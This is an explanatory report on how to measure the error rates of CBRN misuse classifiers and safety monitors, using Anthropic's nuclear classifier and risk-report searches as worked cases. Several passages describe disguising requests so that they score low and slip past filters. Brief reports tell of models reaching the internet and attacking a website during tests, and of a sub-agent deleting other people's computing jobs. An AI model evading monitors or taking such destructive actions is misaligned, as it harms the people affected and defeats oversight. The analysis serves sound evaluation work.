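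The two Bayesian columns use priors meant to express ignorance, but one gives limits about 50% higher than the other in all but the smallest samples. Winkler and colleagues conclude that neither prior is really neutral when the count is zero. Both treat *p* as equally likely to be above or below 50%, which no doctor would believe about a contrast agent. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. In the contrast-agent example, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk and allowed a 5% chance that the new agent was more than five times as dangerous. With this prior, the upper limit after 167 patients without a reaction fell from 1.8% to 0.11%.

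An informed prior could easily push the estimate for a CBRN classifier in the other direction. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the precision formula predicts that about nine flags in ten will be wrong. Suppose an analyst gives that prediction the weight of ten flags (*a* = 9, *b* = 1). After 20 flags without an error, the analyst's average estimate of the false share is 9/30, or 30%. After 300, it is 9/310, or about 3%. Someone with good reason to expect mostly wrong flags should therefore remain unpersuaded after 20 correct ones but be largely persuaded after 300. Agreeing on a prior is hard because a developer and an outside critic would probably choose different ones. A published figure is easier to use if it includes the plain counts, so that readers can apply their own priors.

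### If the reviewers read every flag

A developer might object that an upper limit isn't needed when people read every flag, because the limit accounts for sampling error and no sample was taken. If perfect reviewers read all 400 of last month's flags and found them correct, the false share of those flags was exactly 0%.

This is correct about last month. When reviewers read only part of a fixed set, the uncertainty comes from the unread part and falls to zero as they finish. Suppose they read a random sample of the 400 flags and find no wrong ones. The middle column gives the largest number of wrong flags the whole set could contain with at least a 5% chance of this result. The last column gives the limit for the classifier's long-run false share.

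| Flags read, of 400 | Most wrong flags last month | Upper limit on the long-run false share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (2.5%) | 3.0% |
| 200 | 4 (1.0%) | 1.5% |
| 300 | 2 (0.5%) | 1.0% |
| 400 | 0 (0%) | 0.75% |

The middle column is the right one for some purposes, such as when a developer has read every flag from last month and wants to know whether it wrongly banned anyone. It needs no confidence interval for that. But people usually cite such a result to support a claim about the classifier, for instance that a university can adopt the model without its biologists losing access. That claim concerns future flags, and last month's 400 are a sample of what the classifier does, even though the developer read all of them. If 0.5% of flags were false in the long run, a month with 400 flags would have no false ones 13% of the time.

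A developer can estimate the chance of a mistake next month directly. Winkler and colleagues note that predicting the number of false positives in further trials requires the whole posterior distribution, which is the prior updated with the results. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next *k* flags are all correct after *n* correct ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). For 400 correct flags this month and 400 flags next month, that is 401/801, so the chance of at least one wrong flag next month is about 50%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 29%. Under either prior, one or two wrong flags next month would be unsurprising after zero this month.

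These calculations are also valid only if next month resembles last month. If the developer changes the threshold or releases a model that attracts more biologists, the upper limit no longer holds, no matter how many flags the reviewers read before the change.

Anthropic's staff read all 62 of the contractor transcripts described earlier, so their count of zero for that group has no sampling uncertainty. The Next Web reports that they also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and again found no clearly concerning misuse. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, as many as 34 of the 378 could have contained clear misuse, and it still wouldn't be surprising to find none in the sample. This matters because Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been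 enough.

### Flags from one user or one news event

The limits so far assume that each flag is an independent trial, but real flags often come in groups. A toxicologist who works on one grant proposal all week might trigger 20 flags. Once a reviewer has decided that the first is correct, the other 19 will probably be correct for the same reason, so reading them adds little information about the classifier.

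Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of flags in each group, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the labels within a group are. If ρ is 0, two flags from the same user are no more likely to share a label than two flags from different users, and if ρ is 1, all of a user's flags have the same label. Dividing the number of flags by *D* gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent flags that would be equally informative.

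Suppose that the invented service's 400 flags come from 40 users with ten flags each, and that all 400 are correct.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit on the false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 7.2% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the limit. At a correlation of 1, reviewing all 400 flags is only as informative as reviewing one flag from each of the 40 people.

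Putting the effective sample size into the zero-count formula is an approximation, and it assumes that the groups are of similar size. If one user accounts for half the flags, a count of zero is weaker evidence than the formula implies. A developer also cannot estimate ρ from a review that found no false positives, because the labels are all the same and so don't vary between users or within them. It could instead take ρ from an earlier month in which reviewers found some false positives. Without such a month, it can set ρ to 1 and use the number of users as the sample size, which will usually be too pessimistic but needs no further assumptions.

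A group may also consist of unrelated people reacting to the same news. Suppose the 400 correct flags came from a quiet month, and a missile test the following month leads thousands of people to ask how warheads work. If the classifier wrongly flags 50 of these conversations in addition to its usual 400 correct flags, 11% of that month's flags are false, although the limit from the quiet month was 0.75%. All 400 flags in the sample came from a single month of news, so they contained almost no information about how the classifier behaves when a subject suddenly becomes popular.

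### The test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a real example of a count of zero from a small test. The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025. NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency used that work to draw up its list of risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

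Testing was difficult because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. It reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, produced no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

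Anthropic did not give the number of benign prompts, but the three percentages are enough to work out their share. Let *h* be the harmful share of the test set. The classifier was right on 94.8% of the harmful prompts and on all of the benign ones, so

accuracy = 0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 − 0.052*h*.

Setting this equal to 0.962 gives *h* = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%, so only about 27% of the prompts were benign. Because the published percentages are rounded, that figure could be anywhere from 25% to 29%.

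An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts in total, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. If there were exactly 300, about 81 were benign, and the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%. With 600 prompts, it would be about 1.8%. Because the developer chose the mix of prompts, this limit applies to the false-positive rate and not to the false share, which the earlier table covers for samples of flags from real traffic.

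The accuracy figure also depends heavily on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt in this test would have been 73% accurate. In a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate. Reporters can confuse the error rates behind such a figure. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% of harmful conversations that the classifier missed as benign conversations that it had labelled harmful, and was later corrected. The original wording implied a false-positive rate of 5.2%, but the test found no false positives.

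The upper limit of 3.6% is probably too low, for two reasons. Anthropic repeated the cycle of testing and refinement to improve precision. If it reused prompts between rounds, it had already corrected the classifier's mistakes on them, so a count of zero is weaker evidence than it would be on new prompts. The prompts were also variations on the NNSA's examples, so they may have formed groups of similar prompts. If the 81 benign prompts came from nine examples with nine variations each, and the correlation within groups (ρ) were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.6, the effective sample about 31, and the upper limit about 9%.

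### What the test implied for live traffic

Anthropic wrote that the results suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". Eighty-one benign prompts cannot support such a broad claim. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.6% would flag about one legitimate discussion in 28.

The gap is much wider for precision. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 94.8% of the harmful ones, a false-positive rate of 3.6% gives a precision of about 0.3%, or roughly one correct flag in 380, while a rate of zero gives 100%. The test result is compatible with both rates, so precision on live traffic remains almost completely unknown. To show that at least half of the flags would be correct at this prevalence, Anthropic would have needed to test about 32,000 benign prompts without a false positive.

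The figure of 0.3% is a worst case and a poor guess at the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic than its 5% level implies when combined with other probabilities. Winkler and colleagues show this effect with an example from medical screening. A newborn girl tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a rate of zero makes it certain that she has it. Winkler and colleagues used the data and the advice of medical experts to estimate the chance at about 5%. A high estimate of the false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely, so it is not a cautious choice for a doctor who is afraid of missing it.

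Assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate for a nuclear flag protects users from unfair bans, but it also gives investigators a reason to ignore a flag that deserves attention. The developer needs its best estimate of precision to make decisions about individual flags. The upper limit on the false-positive rate is useful for checking whether a public claim goes beyond the evidence.

The worst case also assumes that the classifier flags all benign traffic as often as the benign test prompts, which were about nuclear subjects. A classifier that flagged 3.6% of benign questions about reactors would almost certainly flag a much smaller share of cover letters. If it never flags anything unrelated to nuclear subjects, and one nuclear conversation in a hundred is harmful, the same limit of 3.6% gives a precision of about 21%, compared with 0.3% in the worst case. Most flags would still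 be wrong. Anthropic did not publish the share of nuclear conversations that are harmful, and the precision depends on that share more than on anything in the test.

A larger test might be hard to arrange because Anthropic relied on the NNSA to check the labels. Salem reported in March 2026 that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its products. In August, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the broader restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

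### What happened on live traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic, where it caught prompts from the company's own red-teamers. They were testing Claude and did not know about the classifier, so this was a fair check that it worked outside the laboratory. But the red-teamers had made their prompts deliberately concerning, so these prompts were probably easier to detect than a careful attacker's questions.

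The classifier also flagged the benign conversations mentioned earlier, in which people asked Claude about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons back into the news. These errors show that the false-positive rate on real traffic is above zero, which the test had left open, and they are consistent with the limit of 3.6%. Anthropic reported that the classifier still performed well, but it did not say how many conversations the classifier had flagged or how many of those were benign, so its precision is unknown.

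The company attributed the difference to the test data, which consisted of clearly harmful and clearly benign exchanges, while real conversations often fell between the two. More prompts of the same kind would have lowered the statistical upper limit on the false positive rate without revealing this weakness. With no errors on 3,000 benign prompts, the limit would have been 0.1% for prompts like those in the test. It would not have applied to anxious questions about that week's news if the test had included nothing similar.

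Anthropic corrected the errors by summarizing several flagged conversations together. Flags that come in groups make a confidence limit harder to calculate, but here the grouping supplied context that each conversation lacked.

The summaries corrected the classifier's mistakes only after it had made them, so a count of false positives depends on whether the developer takes it before or after the summaries. If 50 of 400 flags are benign conversations about the news and the summaries clear all 50, a reviewer who sees only the remaining 350 may find no false positives. That zero would apply to the classifier and summaries combined, but at least 12.5% of the classifier's flags would still have been false. If the classifier blocked conversations in real time, the 50 users would have lost their answers before any summary was written.

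## Which conversations reach a reviewer

The summaries that cleared the Middle East conversations are one example of a filter between a classifier and its reviewers. A large service may have several such filters, and each removes some of the classifier's mistakes before a reviewer can count them.

### From the first block to the last reader

Suppose the invented service's classifier blocks an exchange as soon as its score passes the threshold, so the user loses the answer. A larger model then rereads each of the month's 400 blocked exchanges and clears those that look harmless. An analyst skims a summary of each remaining exchange and passes only the most worrying to expert reviewers, who read them in full.

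| Stage | Harmful | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks the exchange | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| After the automatic check | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| After triage, when experts read it | 30 | 0 | 100% |

Nine-tenths of the blocks were mistakes, but the experts can truthfully report that they read every case they received and found no false positives. Their count also leaves out 10 of the 40 harmful exchanges, which the two filters discarded.

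Which stage's flags to count depends on when the user is blocked. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the second stage runs before any refusal, so a user notices nothing if it clears the exchange, and the final flags are the ones to review. In the invented service, the developer should review the 400.

A filter's effect on precision is easy to calculate with odds, the number of harmful flags for each benign one. The filter multiplies the odds by the share of harmful flags it keeps, divided by the share of benign flags it keeps. The automatic check kept 90% of the harmful flags and 6.7% of the benign ones, a ratio of 13.5, so it raised the odds from 1:9 (10% precision) to 1.5:1 (60% precision).

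Real filters can be far stronger. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude for signs that the model is misbehaving. This task differs from catching weapons requests but has the same structure. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the second automatic stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. If a filter that strong kept half of the true positives, it would raise a precision of 1% to about 48%. A reviewer who saw only the remaining flags would think the first monitor was right about half the time, even though 99 of every 100 of its flags were wrong.

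Computer security teams have long worked with raw alerts of this quality. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule's pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A topic rule would count that 49% as true positives, but an intent rule would not.

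Analysts usually respond to such noise by adding an exclusion, which stops a rule from firing in a particular harmless circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. An attacker could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, and so stop the rule from firing, just by choosing a suitable filename.

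A developer of CBRN classifiers could easily make the same trade. If its automatic check learned to clear anything that resembled a commit hash, reviewers would no longer see false positives of that kind or harmful requests encoded to look like a commit hash. Precision at the last stage would improve, partly because those attacks no longer reached reviewers.

### Verification bias in medical tests

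Doctors have a similar problem, called verification bias, when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Often only a biopsy can confirm whether a patient has the disease, and doctors readily perform one on people who test positive but seldom on people who test negative. If they then judge the test only on the patients who had a biopsy, they get the wrong error rates.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test.

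| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Had a biopsy | 100 | 90 |
| Biopsy found the disease | 60 | 3 |

Among the 190 patients who had a biopsy, 63 have the disease and the test was positive for 60 of them, an apparent recall of 95%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients who tested negative. If the disease is equally common in the other nine-tenths, the test missed 30 people rather than 3.

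Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for this in 1983. The biopsies give a fair estimate of how common the disease is among people who tested positive, and separately among people who tested negative. The correction applies each estimate to everyone with that test result, and only then calculates the error rates. Write *T*⁺ and *T*⁻ for the shares of all patients who test positive and negative, and *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ for the shares of those two groups who have the disease. Then

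recall = *T*⁺*h*⁺ / (*T*⁺*h*⁺ + *T*⁻*h*⁻).

Here that is 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.033), or 67%.

| | Patients with a biopsy only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60/63 = 95% | 60/90 = 67% |
| False-positive rate | 40/127 = 31% | 40/910 = 4.4% |
| Precision | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |

The uncorrected figures greatly overstate how often the test detects the disease in people who have it, and greatly understate how often healthy people test negative. Precision doesn't change, because every patient who tested positive had a biopsy.

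The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the doctors' choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to the disease. If they picked the 90 because those patients looked ill, the other 810 are probably healthier and the corrected recall of 67% is too low. Doctors who recorded the symptoms can fix this by correcting separately for patients with and without them.

A developer that reads every flagged exchange and no others has an extreme case of verification bias. If it calculated its error rates from only those exchanges, recall would be 100%, because any case the classifier missed would be unflagged and therefore unread. The false-positive rate would also be 100% if even one flag were wrong, because every benign exchange it read would have been flagged. The Begg–Greenes correction can't help, because estimating *h*⁻ requires some labels from unflagged traffic.

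The reviewed flags give an accurate estimate of the classifier's precision only if they are representative of all the flags, and in the invented service they aren't. The developer can fix that with little extra reading by sampling what the filters discarded. Suppose it reads all 30 exchanges that the analyst dropped and a random 34 of the 340 that the automatic check cleared. It would find 6 harmful exchanges among the 30. Among the 34 it would most likely find none, or perhaps one, which would represent ten of the 340. These 64 extra readings would change its estimate of precision from 100% to 36/400 (9%) or 46/400 (11.5%), which is close to the true value.

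### Appeals and complaints

User reports of mistakes can't replace a review, because most people who encounter a false positive have little reason to report it. A blocked Claude user can rephrase the question or switch to an older model instead of complaining. Someone with a single homework question may just close the window, and a biologist wrongly suspected of weapons work might prefer not to contact the developer about it.

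If one in twenty wrongly blocked users complains, the invented service receives 18 complaints about its 360 mistaken blocks. If the developer upholds all 18 and assumes that the other 382 blocks were correct, it would report a precision of 95.5%, when the true figure is 10%.

Successful appeals give a lower limit on the number of mistakes. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for all kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). If a company with that many bans reversed a hypothetical 15,000 of them on appeal, at least 1% of its bans would have been wrong, but the true share could be 2% or 20%.

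The number of complaints also depends on things unrelated to the classifier, such as how visible the feedback button is. A laboratory with a paid account and a stalled project will probably complain more often than a curious teenager, so complaints overrepresent some kinds of mistake. People with harmful requests can appeal too, so someone still has to label each appeal under the same rule as the flags. Complaints are better for discovering new kinds of mistake, such as the commit hashes, than for counting them.

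### Finding harmful exchanges that the classifier missed

To estimate recall, reviewers must read unflagged traffic, but when missed harmful exchanges are rare, a simple random sample must be very large to include any. Suppose the invented service's classifier caught 40 harmful exchanges and missed 60, for a recall of 40%. The 60 it missed are among almost 10 million unflagged exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance of including one, reviewers would need to read about 500,000 exchanges. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

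Anthropic's search for cases where its models had reached the open internet during tests illustrates how easily random sampling can miss rare incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four such incidents. In one, a model attacked a company's website in four separate runs. Even if each incident had left traces in ten transcripts, a random sample of a million of those transcripts would have missed all four incidents about 92% of the time.

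Sampling by the classifier's score is more efficient because a harmful exchange that the classifier missed is more likely to have scored just below the threshold than near zero. Reviewers should therefore read a large share of the near misses and a small share of everything else.

| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Number read | Chance of selection | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
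| Just below threshold | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Middle | 97,600 | 4,880 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 990 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers read 6,870 exchanges and find 21 harmful ones that the classifier missed. Some exchanges were much more likely to be selected for review than others, so each harmful one has to count as the number of exchanges it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. An exchange with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 when it is selected, so on average it contributes 1 to the total. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, gives an estimate of 60 missed harmful exchanges. The classifier caught 40, so its estimated recall is 40%. Counting each of the 21 only once would give 66%.

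However, a single harmful exchange found in the low band would have cut estimated recall from 40% to 0.4%, because it would have added 10,000 to the estimated total of harmful exchanges. The reviewers found none among the 990 they read, but by the rule of three the band could still contain up to about 30,000. The developer has to read far more of the band or argue on other grounds that it contains very few harmful exchanges.

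Low scores are least reliable as evidence of safety for the attackers who matter most. Someone who calls a reagent a food flavoring is trying to get a low score, and sampling by that score will direct reviewers to other conversations. A developer can reduce this problem by having a different model score the same traffic and sampling heavily wherever either score is high. *Beyond Simulations* found its 80 missed cases this way, with a separate model as judge. The judge also needs to be checked, since it may miss some of the same cases as the classifier.

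Weighting also requires every exchange to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, lists the rates at which Anthropic samples its internal traffic for the monitoring described earlier. One monitor covers 25% of the riskier actions by common coding agents, so each case found there would represent 4. It covers 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, so each case there would represent 500. The rate for all remaining traffic is 0.02%, but the sampling is inconsistent, so nobody could calculate a reliable weight.

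Some internal use had no chance of being selected for review. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Weighting the monitored traffic could not have revealed the incident.

### A security audit that read both sides

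Kraishan (2026) labelled both flagged and unflagged items in *Same Name, Different Server*, so the audit gives real numbers for these calculations. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers that let AI models use outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The scanner searched for patterns typical of eight classes of security weakness and found none in one class. Kraishan drew 42 findings from each of the other seven, at most one per server, and labelled all 294 by hand, along with 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. He counted findings he couldn't decide as false positives.

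Of the 294 findings, 165 were correct, so pooled precision was 56%. That figure weights every class equally, although some were much more common than others. The table weights each class by the number of servers the scanner flagged for it.

| Class of weakness | Servers flagged | Weight (servers ÷ 42) | Correct, of 42 | Estimated correct servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 1,373 | 32.7 | 30 | 981 |
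| No fixed version for outside software | 425 | 10.1 | 39 | 395 |
| Fetches unchecked web addresses | 191 | 4.5 | 30 | 136 |
| Possible command injection | 152 | 3.6 | 7 | 25 |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 | 3.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 2.4 | 16 | 38 |
| Passes on the caller's credentials | 98 | 2.3 | 33 | 77 |
| All | 2,465 | | 165 of 294 | 1,682 |

The weighted precision is 1,682/2,465, or 68%, which is higher than 56% because the most common class was one of the more reliable ones. To correct his results, Kraishan multiplied the number of servers in each class by that class's precision rather than the pooled figure. This reduced the apparent share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. A CBRN developer whose reviewers read equal numbers of chemical, biological and nuclear flags would need the same adjustment before quoting one precision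 for all of them.

Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real weakness, and in both cases the server passed on its caller's credentials. Within the labelled sample, the scanner had therefore caught 33 such cases and missed 2, a recall of 94%. But Kraishan had read nearly half of the flagged servers in that class and only a tiny fraction of the unflagged files. The scanner examined 248,817 files and reported 4,719 findings, so at least 244,000 files had none. If the 120 were a random selection, each represents about 2,000 files, and the two misses represent about 4,000 (95% interval about 1,100 to 14,000).

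Among those flagged, only about 77 servers actually had that weakness. Files and servers are different units, and several of the missed files could belong to one server, so the two figures don't give an exact recall. But almost any reasonable conversion puts it well below 94%. Kraishan notes that recall across the whole population can't be determined from his data, and treats the miss rate as a limit on how far his results understate the problem. Even a miss rate of 1.7% can make recall much lower than it first appears when the unflagged group is large enough. One person assigned all the labels, so the results also depend on that person's judgement.

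### Anthropic's search of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a much larger search, covering the contractor traffic discussed earlier. About 50,000 people rated or tested the company's models, producing around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. A software setting intended for internal use had turned off both the biological classifiers and the logging of what they would have flagged. As The Next Web quotes the report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A count of false positives on these platforms would therefore have been zero for eleven months, because no flags were recorded.

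To find out what it had missed, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biology in everything the contractors had written. The search flagged the 1,197 transcripts described earlier, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Staff read all 62 from other sources and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse in these 92. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is mentions anyone reading the 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

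Neither account describes anyone reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag, so there is no *h*⁻ from which to estimate recall or the number of harmful transcripts it missed. The Next Web reports that the model examined the human turns. If it didn't also examine Claude's answers, it could have missed requests that seemed harmless until Claude answered them. Cunningham and colleagues scored prompts and answers together to address this weakness. According to rud.is, the search also covered only retained transcripts, so it couldn't have found any that Anthropic had deleted.

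Anthropic's main argument that the harm was small is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of these conversations were short. This argument doesn't depend on high recall. A longer project would also have given the search more chances to catch it. If Sonnet 5 caught only 20% of well-disguised requests, it would miss all of 20 such transcripts only about 1% of the time.

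There are two objections to this. A disguise that worked once would probably work again, so the 20 chances aren't independent. Also, thezvi doubts that a dangerous project needs many conversations, since someone stuck on one step may need only one answer. If that is right, a search that misses most disguised requests would probably miss an attacker who needs to make only one.

The red-teaming transcripts could be used to test the search. The people who ran those exercises presumably know roughly how many conversations asked for dangerous biology, but neither account gives the number. If Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of 400 such conversations, its recall on deliberate attempts was about 95%, but if there were 4,000, it was about 9%. Anthropic could also run its production classifiers over the same 133 million exchanges. Nothing blocked those conversations, so reviewers could judge complete answers.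 When a classifier blocks a response in normal use, reviewers often have to guess what the model would have written.

The company concluded from the episode that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its February risk rating from very low to low, because the February report didn't cover the contractor platforms.

### Anthropic's check of filtered training data

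The claim about training data at the start of this report appears from the outside to rest on much less human review. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier to score the documents in a model's training set and removed those above a threshold. They don't say how many of the flagged samples they read or how they chose them, and they don't mention reading any of the documents they kept.

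How documents are chosen for review could greatly affect the measured precision. Suppose a filter removes 100,000 documents and is right about all of the 10,000 with the highest scores but only half of the rest. A reviewer who reads only from those 10,000 will find no mistakes, while a random sample of all the removed documents would show a precision of about 55%.

Chen and colleagues compared a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, which gives evidence about both kinds of error without anyone reading documents. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, where guessing gives 25%, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, about a third of the distance to guessing. So the filter removed relevant material, but the model still scored above chance, either because of harmful documents that the filter missed or because of ordinary science. Accuracy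 on harmless chemistry and biology questions didn't fall significantly, so any false positives did little measurable damage, although a benchmark average could hide the loss of a narrow subject.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues also tested a classifier based on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did better than the small classifier on synthetic test documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 compared with 0.94. But when they used it as a second step after the small classifier, filtering slightly raised the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions instead of reducing it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If the second step worked by clearing some of the first classifier's flags, it probably cleared documents that the model could learn dangerous science from. A reviewer who read only the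 documents that both classifiers flagged might well have found every flag correct.

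## How knowing about the flag affects reviewers, and how to blind them

Even a representative sample of flags is weak evidence about a classifier if reviewers tend to agree with its flags. The limits calculated earlier for a count of zero assumed that reviewers made no mistakes. But real reviewers know before they read an exchange that a system built to detect weapons requests has flagged it.

### What pushes a reviewer towards "harmful"

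A reviewer who knows that an exchange was flagged starts with an expectation about whether it is harmful. Suppose the reviewer believes that nine flags in ten are correct, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the next exchange is harmful. If its wording is three times as common in benign exchanges as in harmful ones, the odds fall to 3 to 1 that it is harmful, and the reviewer confirms the flag. In a queue that was half harmful and half benign, the same text would have given odds of 3 to 1 that the exchange was benign.

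The reviewer has reasoned correctly, and an investigator deciding whether to look into an account should use the flag as evidence in the same way. But the reviewer's verdict is a poor test of the classifier, because it depends mostly on the classifier's own output. Confirmation bias makes this worse when the flag also leads the reviewer to read the text more suspiciously.

Reviewers can also defer to the machine, which is called automation bias. A deferential reviewer stops looking for evidence because the software seems to have done that work already, whereas a reviewer with a strong expectation still weighs the text. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

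The two possible mistakes also have very unequal consequences. A reviewer who clears a real weapons request may feel responsible for a catastrophe, while one who confirms a flag on a harmless request denies a stranger an answer. Someone who considers the first mistake 20 times as bad will confirm a flag whenever they think the request has more than about a 5% chance of being harmful. They would apply the same threshold even if they didn't know the classifier had flagged the request.

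Finally, the reviewer may have a stake in the result. If the engineer who built the classifier reviews its flags, every "benign" verdict counts against their own work. The person who wrote the policy has a subtler problem, since they may apply what they meant it to cover instead of what they wrote.

### Fingerprint examiners and stories about the case

Forensic scientists have studied expectation by showing experts the same evidence twice with different background information. In an experiment that Itiel Dror and David Charlton published in 2006, six experienced fingerprint examiners each received eight pairs of prints, each with one print from a crime scene and one from a suspect. The examiners did not know they had judged the same pairs years earlier, four as matches and four as non-matches. Half of the pairs came with a remark that contradicted the earlier verdict, for instance that the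 suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

The examiners changed 6 of their 48 verdicts, four among the 24 pairs with a remark and two among the 24 without. This difference is weak evidence that the remarks mattered, because if the six changes had fallen at random, at least four would have been among the pairs with a remark about a third of the time. The result is better evidence that experts contradict themselves on hard cases, since five of the six changes involved pairs that other experts had rated difficult.

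An earlier experiment by Dror and colleagues used a much more suggestive story. Five examiners each saw a pair of fingerprints they had called a match about five years earlier. A colleague told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original verdict. The experiment was tiny and had no comparison group, but four changed verdicts out of five are hard to explain without the story.

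In all four changes that followed a remark in the larger experiment, the examiner withdrew a match. When the remark suggested guilt, examiners changed none of the 12 non-matches to a match. A false match can send an innocent person to prison, so examiners may need more persuading to declare a match than to withdraw one. CBRN reviewers probably worry more about missing harmful content, in which case a flag would easily persuade them to call something harmful.

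### Doctors and false alarms from software

Medical experiments resemble flag review more closely, because the doctor sees a machine's finding and has to accept or reject it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, the researchers showed them made-up results, which the radiologists believed came from AI programs. These results showed an abnormality for eight patients without cancer.

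Without any AI result, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan for 51.4% of those eight patients. When the AI gave a false alarm, the share rose to 86.0% if they thought the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and to 80.5% if they thought it would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that doctors are less willing to contradict the software when there is a record of it. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, the radiologists were wrong about half the time even without a false alarm, which suggests that hiding a flag removes only part of the reviewers' error.

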